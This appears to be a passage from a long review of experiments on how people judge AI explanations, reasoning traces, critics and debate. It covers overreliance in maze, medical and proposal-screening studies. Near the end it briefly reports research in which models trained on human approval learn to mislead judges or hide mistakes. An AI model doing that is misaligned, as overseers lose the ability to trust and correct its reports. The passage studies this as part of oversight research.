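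Fewer people opened all the documents when they had explanations: 55% and 57% in the two groups with explanations, compared with 83% in the control group. People seem to have used the explanations in place of some of the evidence, and their decisions became neither better nor worse. This seems to have saved effort without doing harm here, but the researchers had checked the explanations and edited some of them. If an explanation misreported its documents, a reader who skipped the documents would be less likely to notice. Some participants caught problems by comparing the explanations with the documents, and one wrote, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic."

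People who trusted the AI more said they used its explanations more and the documents less. The correlations were modest (0.26 and −0.29) and do not show whether the trust or the pattern of use came first. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and some participants used the presence of statistics as a shortcut for judging a document reliable.

Every group could open the documents, so the experiment cannot show how much having the evidence helped. Choosing to do more research also doesn't prove that someone recognised an error, since a cautious person might choose it for every claim. The researchers had first asked people whether each claim was true, but in trial sessions people read the documents and ignored the AI. The researchers then changed the question and set a limit of five minutes per claim. People may not need the AI's explanation when they have time and can easily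 reach the evidence.

### When checking is worth the effort

An older series of experiments helps explain these results. By the early 2020s, several studies had found that explanations did not reduce overreliance, and some researchers blamed fixed biases in human thinking. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, proposed that people instead weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain, though not always consciously. An explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking much easier.

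Suppose, as an invented example, that a correct answer earns ten cents, the AI is right 80% of the time, and anyone who checks always finds the right answer. Accepting the AI's answer without checking earns eight cents on average, so checking is worthwhile only if the effort costs less than two cents. If someone can solve the problem alone for one cent's worth of effort, they will do so with or without an explanation. If solving it alone would cost five cents and an explanation cuts the cost of checking to one, they will check the answer instead of just accepting it. If reading the explanation costs three cents, they will go back to accepting the AI's answer.

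Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this account in five studies with 731 people, using mazes like those Fok and Weld later discussed. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI named one. The AI was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people had scored alone in trials. The explanation was a line from the start to the chosen exit. When the AI was wrong, the line passed through a wall.

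In the first study, 340 people worked on mazes of 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares. The drawn line made no clear difference to overreliance in the small and medium mazes but reduced it in the large ones, where tracing a route unaided is hardest. The researchers' theory correctly predicted that difficulty would matter, but they had expected an effect in the medium mazes too. Later studies varied how hard the explanation was to read. Some participants got the route as written directions ("left, up, right, up"), which they had to follow square by square. Others saw a line that stopped at the wall or changed colour after it. The easier the explanation was to check, the more it reduced overreliance. Higher pay for correct answers also reduced it.

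The mazes favoured explanations because every wrong answer came with a visible error that anyone could find by following the line. A language model's trace for a wrong answer may contain no such obvious error, and finding the faulty step can be as hard as solving the problem. The maze results therefore do not show that ordinary written explanations reduce overreliance.

This account predicts that people will skip checking a long trace and follow the AI, because checking takes a lot of work. Many people in Fernandes and colleagues' full-trace group said they did this. Fernandes and colleagues present the result as evidence against the account, but they misread the account as predicting that laborious explanations make people rely on AI more carefully. The fact-checking results also fit the account. Opening a document took one click, and almost everyone opened at least one. Warren and colleagues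 note that in earlier studies that gave links to outside websites, only 10% to 28% of people clicked on them.

### Analogies

If effort is the obstacle, comparisons with familiar things might reduce it. *Opening the Analogical Portal to Explainability* (He, Balayn and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 280 people, most of whom said they knew nothing about skin cancer. Participants judged 14 photographs of skin lesions as benign or malignant, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right on ten of them. The AI based its advice on medical features such as streaks and dots. The researchers gave some of these features neutral names, such as "Streaks – type 1", to avoid revealing what the features meant.

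One group saw only the advice. Another also saw a terse label, such as that the absence of type 1 streaks was "strong evidence". A third group got a plain sentence saying how much the feature mattered, for example that type 1 streaks are definitely a sign of malignancy, so their absence supports a benign diagnosis. The last two groups got this sentence with an analogy, which one group saw automatically and the other saw only on request. The analogy for streaks was that a beak is a definite sign of a bird. Members of the public had written 600 analogies for the project, and the researchers kept the 37 they considered clear and accurate.

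The plain sentence helped when people's first judgement differed from the AI's. Their final answer was then correct 65% of the time, compared with about 50% for people given the advice alone or the terse label. Adding an analogy lowered the 65% to 51%, or to 55% if people had to ask for the analogy. No format helped people learn which features indicated cancer. Overall accuracy was between 62% and 65% in every group, below the AI's 71%.

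The plain sentence worked mainly by getting people to accept good advice. People who had started with a wrong answer switched to the AI's correct one 70% of the time, compared with 53% for those who saw only the advice. The plain sentence did little to help people resist bad advice. When the AI was wrong, people who had started with the right answer kept it 35% of the time with the plain sentence, 32% with advice alone and 48% with the terse label, but these differences were not statistically reliable.

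Many participants could not see how analogies about birds and beaks related to medicine. Half of those who could ask for the analogies found them helpful, compared with about a quarter of those who were shown them automatically. One complained that the analogies were "essentially saying water is wet". The analogy repeated the point of the sentence before it, that a sign was strong. All the groups given explanations took longer and reported more mental effort than the group given only advice, so the analogies did not make the task easier.

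Analogies can also convey how reliable an AI is overall. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) tested this on loan decisions in two studies, with 281 and 248 participants. Analogies from familiar areas of life explained what it meant that the AI was right 75% of the time. They had a limited effect on trust and no significant effect on how well people relied on the system. The researchers suspect that participants understood the figure well enough but overestimated their own skill at judging loans. Analogies did better in research on medical risk that the paper reviews, where comparisons such as "as a car alarm is to theft" improved people's answers to statistical problems. People who were good with numbers improved on the hard problems, and less numerate people improved on the easy ones.

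These experiments tested analogies for a quantity, either the strength of a piece of evidence or the accuracy of a system. Levy and colleagues instead use an analogy for a process when they compare reasoning traces to a whiteboard. This comparison lets a reader work out something new, such as why a trace might contain private abbreviations. We can infer little from the results for skin lesions and loans about whether comparisons of that kind help people follow an argument.

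### Jargon and plain language

In nine experiments with 6,698 people, Cruz and Lombrozo (2025, *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*) found that jargon can make a scientific explanation more satisfying to lay readers while making it harder to understand. Readers assumed that the unfamiliar terms filled gaps in explanations that would otherwise seem incomplete.

The experiments used explanations of scientific facts, so they do not measure how jargon affects people's use of AI advice. But the same effect would be a serious problem for anyone trying to criticise AI reasoning. A technical term in place of a missing step could make the gap harder to notice and leave the reader more satisfied. User ratings could then lead developers to choose wording that hides gaps.

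*RELAY* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied summaries of medical research for people without medical training. Fifty participants each worked through six scientific abstracts. For the first three, they read an existing plain-language summary by an expert. For the other three, they asked a chatbot at least three questions, and it then wrote a new summary based on those questions. Participants understood more with the personalised summaries, as measured by questions that medical annotators had selected, and rated them more highly.

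Several things besides personalisation could explain the improvement. The expert-written summaries always came first, so people had more practice by the time they reached the personalised ones. Chan and colleagues chose this order because talking to the chatbot might teach people skills that would help with the other summaries. They found no steady improvement within either half of the study, which counts somewhat against practice as the explanation. In the chatbot half, people also discussed the research before reading about it, and that alone could have helped. The results cover only the 50 people who completed every stage, out of 83 who began.

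The study also found that personalisation could increase the risk of false statements and of reinforcing readers' existing beliefs. A reader who asks only about a treatment's benefits may get a summary that focuses on them. An earlier experiment, which Chan and colleagues cite, found that readers rated AI-written summaries about the same as human-written ones but understood less from them. Comprehension therefore has to be tested separately from ratings. Even a good result shows only that people understood the summary. They could fully understand a plain account of a wrong diagnosis and still believe the diagnosis.

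### The illusion of explanatory depth

People tend to think they understand how things work in much more detail than they do. Rozenblit and Keil (2002) named this the illusion of explanatory depth in *The misunderstood limits of folk science*. They asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, write out step by step how some of the devices worked, and then rate their understanding again. The ratings fell, and the drop was larger for devices than for facts, such as the names of capital cities, or for procedures, such as how to bake biscuits.

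Rozenblit and Keil suggested several reasons why people overestimate their understanding of how things work. People can see many of a device's parts and may mistake this for knowing how the parts work together. They rarely have to give a full explanation, so they seldom find out that they can't. Explanations also have no obvious end point, so people can't tell whether they have succeeded as easily as when they try to recall a capital city.

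A reasoning trace could plausibly produce the same illusion, because it shows many parts of an argument. In the study by Fernandes and colleagues, one participant who saw full traces wrote that the model "guided me step by step", and that participant's group had the largest gap between estimated and actual scores. But the study measured how well people thought they had done, rather than how well they thought they understood the reasoning. People who saw no reasoning also overestimated their scores, by nearly two problems.

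Asking people to try explaining something themselves first reduces the illusion. In experiments by Cruz and Lombrozo, people who did this gave less inflated ratings to poor explanations containing jargon, and judged their own ability to explain more accurately. Someone who has just struggled to explain a step is better placed to notice when a technical term leaves it unexplained.

Fernandes and colleagues therefore recommend that chatbots ask users for their own view before showing the AI's. Their experiment did not test this. The full-trace group had a button that let people think first but did not require it, and that group did worst. In an earlier experiment on a related approach, described by Vasconcelos and colleagues, people had to think before they could use an AI's advice, for instance because they were made to wait for it. They accepted less wrong advice, but also less right advice.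 Asking people to explain first might work better, because it gives them something to compare with the AI's reasoning as well as a reason for doubt. To find out, researchers would have to ask readers to explain an AI's argument in their own words, then measure whether they accept fewer wrong answers without rejecting more right ones.

### From online tasks to real use

Online experiments can isolate the effect of a format because researchers assign people to groups at random. A difference in trust between the summary and answer-only groups must then come from the summaries or from chance. It is harder to know how large such effects would be outside the experiment.

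The AI in these studies is wrong unusually often. It erred on half of the logic problems, engineering problems and factual claims, and on four of the 14 skin lesions. Researchers need many errors to measure how people respond to them, but the error rate also affects which format looks best. In the study by Palod and colleagues, people made correct judgements 60% of the time with either full traces or arguments on both sides. If they accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the study, but the AI was right 90% of the time, their judgements would be correct 72% of the time with traces and 66% with arguments on both sides. If the AI was right only 20% of the time, the figures would be 52% and 56%. In practice, the acceptance rates would probably change too, since people who use an AI every day get some sense of how often it fails.

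The stakes were also low, since participants earned a few pounds or dollars, sometimes with a small bonus for accuracy. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that higher pay reduced overreliance, so someone deciding about their own mortgage might check more carefully than these participants did. A worker with hundreds of cases to clear might check less carefully.

Experiments often show people the explanation automatically, while products may not. ChatGPT, for example, typically keeps its reasoning behind a menu that users can open. Those who open it may be the people who already doubt the answer, and an experiment that shows the reasoning to everyone cannot isolate its effect on them.

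Most sessions lasted 15 minutes to an hour, and participants usually did not learn which of their answers were right. People who use a system for months can discover which kinds of question its explanations mislead them on. They can also lose skills they no longer practise. Fernandes and colleagues acknowledge that their results concern judgement in the moment and do not cover either of these long-term changes.

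Nearly all of these tasks tested how well people use an AI's answers. None required people to identify the step where the AI's reasoning failed or to propose a better one. A person can reject a wrong answer because the explanation was confusing, as many readers of traces seem to have done, without knowing what was wrong with the answer.

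## Experiments with professionals: what expertise adds

Professionals can compare an AI's explanation with what they already know. Their knowledge could help them reject bad advice, or it could make the explanation unnecessary. Recent experiments on skin images, radiology cases and proposals for social projects have had mixed results.

### Lay people and physicians judging skin images

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested both lay people and doctors in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. In their first study, 623 people without medical training each looked at 12 photographs and decided whether they showed melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. A classifier, a program that sorts images into categories, also labelled each photograph. The researchers chose the photographs so that the classifier was right on ten of the 12 for every participant. People got 69.7%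 right alone and 75.8% with the classifier's help. They would have got 83.3% right by copying every label.

One group saw only the verdict and the classifier's confidence in it. The others also got an explanation: a heat map of the areas that had most influenced the verdict, a set of similar photographs with the same diagnosis, or a short text written by GPT-4V, an OpenAI language model that can process images.

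| Change in lay people's accuracy (percentage points) | Classifier right | Classifier wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Text by GPT-4V | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The researchers gave GPT-4V the classifier's diagnosis, right or wrong, and asked it to justify that diagnosis. GPT-4V had no access to the classifier's computation, so its explanations could not reveal how the classifier had reached that diagnosis. In one case, the classifier labelled an irregular but harmless mole a melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote, "The shape of one half does not match the other half." Asymmetry is a standard warning sign of melanoma, but some harmless moles have it too, and a lay reader cannot tell how much it should count. The experiment therefore tested post-hoc arguments for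 an answer, and people might respond differently to a faithful account of how the classifier reached it.

The fall of 21.1 points and the rise of 13.4 can't be compared directly, because people had more accuracy to lose than to gain. Suppose that, working alone, they would have got about 70% of the photographs right whether or not the classifier was right. Then only 30% of their answers could improve where it was right, while 70% could get worse where it was wrong. On this assumption, people who read GPT-4V's text and had disagreed with the classifier switched to its verdict about 44% of the time when it was right and 30% when it was wrong. With the bare verdict, the figures were 28% and 21%. The text made people more willing to switch in both cases, and perhaps slightly better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones.

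The text's influence depended little on its quality. Three dermatologists rated all the explanations. When the classifier was right, even the GPT-4V texts they rated poor raised accuracy about 12 points more than heat maps did. Zewe reports in the MIT News article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that lay people found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic.

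These figures come from the preprint. *Nature Medicine* published the study on 4 August 2026, and *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from Xu's university department, Columbia DBMI, gives matching figures for the published version. It reports a gain of about 13% from written explanations when the AI was right and a loss of about 21% when it was wrong.

### How well the physicians resisted wrong advice

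The second study gave 153 primary care physicians the harder task of naming the disease in each of 12 photographs, for which they could list three candidates. A different classifier, right about 79% of the time, gave them its diagnosis in the same four formats. Their first choice was correct only 11.5% of the time without the classifier, and about 21 percentage points more often with it. They gained most from the bare prediction (25.8 points) and least from the written explanation (17.7 points), but this difference could easily be due to chance. Wrong predictions hardly changed their accuracy in any format.

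Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected the physicians. This may be true, but the task could hardly have shown otherwise, because the physicians were right only 11.5% of the time and so had little accuracy to lose. Scoring an open-ended question for accuracy also makes deference harder to detect. A physician who swaps one wrong diagnosis for another scores zero either way, whereas a lay person who gives up a correct answer for the classifier's wrong one loses a mark.

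The physicians also made limited use of good advice. They would have scored about 79% by copying the classifier, but their first choices scored about 33%. The correct disease was among their three candidates about 60% of the time, so many of them probably listed the classifier's suggestion below their own. They may have been cautious about all of its advice rather than especially good at spotting its mistakes.

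The researchers gave the same task to 320 medical students, which is a fairer comparison than the one with lay people. They called participants deferential if the classifier was also right on every case they got right. The proportion who met this definition was about seven percentage points higher among students than among physicians. But the definition does not require participants to have followed the classifier. A physician who ignored it completely and was right 11.5% of the time would have roughly a three in four chance of missing every case the classifier got wrong, and so of counting as deferential. Students may have met the definition more often partly because they knew less. The same problem affects the finding that deferential lay people were less accurate to begin with (65.8% against 72.5%).

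Written explanations from GPT-4V helped physicians judge how far to trust their own diagnoses. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with the explanations and 0.08 without AI. A physician who knows when a diagnosis is shaky can order a test or refer the patient, so this benefit could matter even if accuracy does not improve.

### Radiologists and step-by-step explanations

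Radiologists did gain from an explanation in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 101 American radiologists, with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience, 20 cases each from a quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case had a short description and one or two scans, and the radiologists typed in a diagnosis. One group worked without AI. The other three groups each saw a different form of advice from the language model GPT-4: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a reason for each, or a diagnosis with a step-by-step explanation.

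Radiologists with step-by-step explanations scored 12.2 points higher than those without AI. The short advice added 5.0 points and the list of five added 2.5, but either gain could have been due to chance. Step-by-step explanations added 7.2 points more than the short advice, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 14.2, so the true advantage could be close to zero.

GPT-4 also diagnosed more cases correctly when it explained its diagnosis step by step (16 of 20) than when it gave the short advice (15 of 20), which confounds the comparison. The extra correct diagnosis could account for up to about five of the 7.2 points, if nearly every radiologist solved that case with the right advice and missed it with the wrong advice.

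Spitzer and colleagues tried to correct for this difference. The step-by-step format still did better in a statistical model that allowed for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. But they found no significant benefit from it when they kept only the cases on which GPT-4 was equally right or equally wrong in all three formats. On those cases, eight of the 20, radiologists scored 94.0% with step-by-step explanations, 95.8% with the list, 89.6% with the short advice and 77.6% without AI. Scores this high suggest that GPT-4 was right on nearly all of these cases, so this check shows little about whether explanations help radiologists catch errors.

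When both GPT-4's diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists gave that diagnosis 30.4% of the time with step-by-step explanations and 30.6% with the short advice. This comparison does not support the researchers' view that step-by-step explanations worked because radiologists could check the reasoning and override mistakes. With the list of five, radiologists gave the first diagnosis 80.0% of the time when both it and the explanation were wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five options seems complete, so doctors stop looking for others.

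Mistakes in a step-by-step explanation also did not stop radiologists from following a correct diagnosis. They followed correct diagnoses 94.0% of the time when the explanation contained an error and 90.8% when it did not. The two sets contain different cases, so the small gap means little, but radiologists seem to have responded more to the diagnosis than to the argument for it. This is good for patients when the diagnosis is right, but it is not evidence that the radiologists found faults in the reasoning.

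The steps may not be how GPT-4 reached the diagnosis either. In the example that Spitzer and colleagues print, the text gives the diagnosis first and then lists reasons for it. Text written after the diagnosis cannot have helped produce it, so the radiologists in this case were reading a post-hoc explanation laid out as steps.

### Explanations that made evaluators reject good proposals

Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, studied a task where nobody can look up the answer. They had 228 evaluators screen 48 proposals submitted to MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with a social purpose. According to an earlier draft, *The Narrative AI Advantage* (2025), 72 were experts and 156 were screeners from the wider community, and GPT-4 supplied the advice. Some evaluators worked without AI,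 some saw a recommendation to pass or reject each proposal, and some saw the recommendation with a written explanation.

The explanations brought no improvement over recommendations alone. The 2025 paper also warned that explanations "may increase" the rejection of promising but unconventional ideas. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), a trade press article, quotes a newer, firmer version of the paper. In that version, recommendations improved decisions only when they came without explanations. Evaluators were especially likely to follow an explained recommendation to reject, and they turned down more proposals that a panel of experts thought should advance. The researchers infer that people read the explanation instead of checking the proposal, and so corrected the AI less often when it was wrong.

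Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's summary of the study, reports that evaluators agreed with the AI about 75% of the time with or without an explanation, compared with 54% for those who never saw its advice. If these figures are right, the explanations changed which recommendations people followed more than how many they followed. The explanations also reduced the opposite error of passing proposals that the experts would have rejected. A bank screening for fraud might welcome that trade, but a competition looking for new ideas would miss some of them.

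In this experiment, a decision counted as correct if it agreed with a panel of four experts. The panel may have misjudged some proposals, especially the unusual ones, and the experiment did not track which projects succeeded.

Expertise did little to stop AI explanations from swaying the evaluators' subjective judgements. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Ayoubi, Boussioux and colleagues, 2024), an earlier conference paper from the project, found this effect at every level of expertise.

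### What an expert can check

An explanation can help an expert if it points to something the expert can see and knows how to interpret. Dermatologists are the best example. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists diagnosed possible melanomas with a plain AI and with one that also gave explanations. Their average accuracy, counting melanomas and harmless moles equally, was 79.9% with the plain AI and 82.7% with explanations. Even so, only 34 of the 76 did better with explanations, while 20 did worse and 22 did the same. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024) tested a system that explained its diagnoses in dermatologists' own terms, and found that the explanations raised doctors' trust in the system and their confidence in their own diagnoses.

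People need knowledge to weigh the evidence they can see. GPT-4V's comment about the asymmetric mole pointed to a feature that lay people could look for in the photograph, but it supported the wrong answer. A dermatologist has seen many harmless asymmetric moles. Xu, quoted by Zewe, says that clinicians compare an explanation with a diagnosis they already have in mind, while lay people may use it to form their opinion.

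Experts also need something they can check. A radiologist who is told that liver masses and enlarged lymph nodes suggest a spreading cancer can look for both on the scan and knows what else might cause them. An expert judging a proposal for a new project can only weigh one argument against another, because nothing in the proposal shows whether the project will succeed. This fits Fok and Weld's view that explanations improve a decision only when they help people verify the answer.

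### Judging before seeing the AI's view

Xu and colleagues also varied when people saw the AI's verdict. Some participants judged each photograph before seeing the verdict. Others saw the verdict at once, then judged again with it hidden. People who saw the verdict first did worse when it was wrong, but final accuracy over all cases was about the same in either order, for both lay people and physicians. Among physicians who read written explanations, the share classed as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the verdict came first, a difference of about four people, since the 153 physicians were spread over eight groups.

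The researchers recommend that doctors commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. Spitzer and colleagues cite contrary research, in which computer suggestions improved diagnosis if physicians saw them before forming a hypothesis but made little difference afterwards. The recommendation and this research are compatible if people tend to keep a view once they have formed it, which protects them from bad advice but also stops them from using good advice. Which effect matters more depends on whether the person or the AI is more often right. The physicians in the skin study were right far less often than the classifier, so keeping their first view would usually have kept them from a correct diagnosis.

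An independent first judgement also shows where the person and the AI disagree. Xu and colleagues suggest asking a second doctor to review a case when the AI's advice substantially changes the first doctor's assessment. This would direct extra attention to the cases most likely to need it, though they have not tested it.

### How the AI's accuracy changes the result

Again, which explanation looks best depends on how often the AI is right. If lay people had reacted the same way to a classifier that was right only half the time, bare verdicts would have lowered their accuracy by about three points and GPT-4V's explanations by almost four. By the study's figures, the written explanations do better than the bare verdict only if the classifier is right more than about 58% of the time. Xu and colleagues also cite an earlier study of primary care physicians diagnosing skin disease. An AI that was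 right 84% of the time narrowed the gap in accuracy between patients with light and dark skin, while one that was right 47% of the time widened it.

In the radiology experiment, GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists, so anything that made them agree with it more often would probably have raised their scores. Researchers could control for this by repeating the experiment with advice that is right on the same ten of the 20 cases in every format. Equal rises in agreement with right and wrong advice would then leave accuracy unchanged. If step-by-step explanations still raised accuracy, the radiologists would have to be using them to tell right advice from wrong.

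## Experiments on finding errors in reasoning that is hard to follow

To test whether people can criticise AI reasoning, researchers in some recent experiments plant a flaw in it and ask people to point to the faulty step. In others, a second AI helps people look for errors, or researchers train the first AI to write reasoning that is easier to check.

### Noticing a flaw and locating it

*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six ways of presenting the reasoning behind an answer. GPT-5 wrote every version. One gave the answer directly, one was a plain step-by-step trace, and one showed the majority answer from five separate attempts. The other three had more structure: a plan followed by its execution, a series of smaller subproblems, and a general template filled in for the specific problem.

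The 50 participants came from university classes. Each worked on school arithmetic, factual questions that draw on several documents, or logic and symbol puzzles. The researchers planted one wrong calculation or false premise in each of 42 traces. Participants read both flawed and correct traces. For each one, they named the step with the error, said there was no error, or said they could not tell.

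| | Preferred overall | Flawed traces flagged | Correct traces flagged | Right step, when people named one | Right step, out of all flawed traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 96.2% | 12.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |
| Plain step-by-step trace | 22% | 91.7% | 7.7% | 95.5% | 87.5% |
| Majority of five attempts | 0% | 93.5% | 12.5% | 73.2% | 65.2% |
| Plan, then execution | 26% | 95.8% | 19.2% | 57.1% | 50.0% |
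| Subproblems | 22% | 92.3% | 20.8% | 90.5% | 73.1% |
| Filled-in template | 14% | 96.3% | 17.4% | 52.2% | 44.4% |

In every format, people noticed an error in more than 90% of flawed traces. The formats differed much more in how often people could locate the error. Readers of plain traces who named a step chose the right one 21 times out of 22, compared with 12 out of 21 for readers of plans. That gap is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Yet more people preferred the plan than any other format.

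Participants also misjudged which format helped them. They most often chose subproblems as the format that made it easiest to see where reasoning went wrong, but they also flagged correct traces most often in that format. The false-alarm rates are uncertain because subproblems produced only five false alarms and plain traces two, each out of about 25 judgements.

The planted flaws may also have differed between formats. Of the 12 readers who found the faulty step in a plan, none correctly identified the type of error, compared with 10 of 21 for plain traces. A mistake in a plan can reappear when the model carries the plan out, so readers could plausibly point to either place. The researchers planted errors in the factual questions only in the subproblem and template formats, so only the figures for these two formats include this kind of task.

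The problems were also easy. Lim and colleagues kept only those that GPT-5 had solved in all six formats, and the traces averaged fewer than four steps. Many participants could probably have solved these school arithmetic problems themselves. The experiment shows that layout affects how well people locate an error in reasoning they can follow, but it does not test reasoning beyond their ability.

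Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, found that people missed many more errors. The researchers gave 24 working professionals 15 items from a modified version of a critical-thinking test that employers use. GPT-5 wrote an analysis and a yes-or-no conclusion for each item. For seven items, the researchers put an error in the conclusion and left the analysis intact, so a careful reader could have seen that the conclusion did not follow.

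Friedman and colleagues estimate that people caught 25% of the wrong conclusions in short responses, 54% in medium ones and 31% in long ones. People accepted between 71% and 81% of the right conclusions. With short responses, they accepted wrong conclusions about as often as right ones. The researchers see a possible advantage for medium length, but there were only seven wrong conclusions, so each length group had just two or three, and some of those questions may have been harder than others. Even the longest response had only 150 words, so we can learn little from the experiment about traces that run to many pages.

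Better tools may help people review explanations in bulk. In a controlled study with limited time, users of *ExCritique* (2026), an interactive visual display for this task, found more problematic explanations than users of a baseline tool.

### Help from a critic

If a reader cannot find a flaw alone, a second model can look for it. Saunders and colleagues (2022) and McAleese and colleagues (2024) worked on models that write critiques for people who judge AI answers. The critic describes a specific fault in an answer, and the judge checks the passage in question, decides whether the fault is real, and gives a verdict on the answer. To train a critic, developers need answers with known faults, which they can get by having another model add faults to correct answers.

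This method assumes that judging an answer is easier than producing one, as Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. That assumption is most in doubt when the error is hard to see. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) note in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that most research on AI help for human judges has not tested subtle, misleading errors, although Saunders and colleagues did test their critic on them.

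*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested a weaker kind of help, a list of things to check that GPT-4 had written about its own answer. In the study, 106 freelancers answered 48 two-choice questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. GPT-4 gave them an answer with reasons for each question, and its answers were right 75% of the time. They then spent about 20 minutes per question researching online, and half of them also received the list. For a translation question, the list included looking up the exact meaning of two Lojban words.

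The list did not help. People who had it got 73% of the questions right, and people without it got 74%. Accepting every answer would have scored 75%. Yet experts had judged that, for the wrong answers, at least one suggestion was likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth. In both groups, doing research made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. A critic that names a specific fault might help more than a list of questions, because it would show the reader where to look.

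An earlier experiment had seemed more promising because people who questioned a chatbot outperformed both the chatbot and people working alone (Bowman et al., 2022). But Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who went beyond a single exchange were less likely to be right. They suspect that many participants answered from their own knowledge when they could and otherwise followed the chatbot. This strategy raises accuracy without anyone finding a fault in the chatbot's reasoning, and it will help less as models surpass the knowledge of the people checking them.

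### Debate before a judge who knows less

In debate, a method Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers over several rounds and can attack each other's claims. A less capable judge then chooses between the answers. The judge only has to recognise the flaw in a false argument once the opposing system has pointed it out, rather than find it unaided. The method works only if defending a falsehood convincingly is harder than refuting it.

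Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge may be able to question it. They assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agrees scores 50%.

In early studies, debate helped judges more reliably when the debaters had information the judge lacked. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) summarise these studies in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate beat consultancy when the debaters had a source text that the judge could not see. In the same kind of setting, Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and that making the debaters more persuasive helped further. When judges heard from only a single consultant, however, a stronger consultant led them to agree with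 it more often and get fewer answers right. Kenton and colleagues (2024), who used weak language models as judges on many tasks, found that when the debaters had no private information, debate did not consistently beat having the judge answer directly.

A debater who can see a text hidden from the judge can quote it, which gives the judge evidence to check. In a dispute about reasoning, the judge may have nothing as easy to check.

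Carro and colleagues tested debate without a hidden text in five experiments with 507 people. The questions were about little-known scientific and technological developments. One question was whether American policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or focused on exploratory research. About half the participants started with a false general belief about the topic. Participants chose an answer, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

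Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy. The rise after debate was statistically significant, but the debate group had started below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of the rise could come from people guessing again. Based on the percentages, this group had about 92 members, which gives its final score a margin of error of roughly ten points. Debate seems to have led some judges to correct wrong answers, but their final accuracy was not reliably better than chance.

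Combining several people's judgements looked better. When Carro and colleagues grouped the participants' answers and took a vote weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Judges who discussed the debate in groups after reading it did not become more accurate, scoring 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Across the debate and discussion groups, 61.3% of all judgements after the debate were right, compared with 74.0% of those made with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100.

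Recchia and colleagues tested a simpler version in which the AI was right more often. They gave 192 people four questions each, three of which the AI answered correctly, and told them that it was right most of the time. Everyone could question GPT-3.5 about the answers, and half first read its arguments for both sides, much like the for-and-against explanations in the experiments with lay readers.

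People improved from 55% to 71% after talking to the AI, but the AI alone scored 75%. Those who had read both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. Reading both arguments made people more cautious. The odds they gave the AI's answer roughly tripled on average, compared with a fivefold rise for the others. They were also more accurate when the AI was wrong, but the researchers had not planned that comparison.

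In 72 of the 192 cases where the AI's initial answer was wrong, the participant still ended up with the right one. In 20 of these, the AI had argued for the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, participants caught the AI contradicting itself, pieced together the answer from several questions, or both. Spotting contradictions is a form of criticism, but it would fail against a model whose false answers were consistent with each other.

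The two studies also make different comparisons. A single adviser looks poor when researchers make it wrong half the time, and much better when it is right 75% of the time and people follow it. Debate would be useful in practice only if judges did better with it than by accepting the AI's direct answer.

### Training a model to write for a checker

Critics and debaters leave the original answer unchanged, but developers can also train a model to write differently. The aims of this training can conflict. A model rewarded only for correct answers may write solutions that nobody can follow. Rewarding a model for solutions that are easy to check may make it less accurate, and rewarding it for human approval may teach it to hide its mistakes.

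Kirchner and colleagues used school mathematics problems to study the conflict between accuracy and ease of checking. When they trained a large model only to get the answer right, it began solving each problem in several ways at once. Its solutions later became largely unintelligible, though they still reached the right answer. Contractors had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was valid. They judged the original model's solutions reliably, but became slower and less accurate as training went on.

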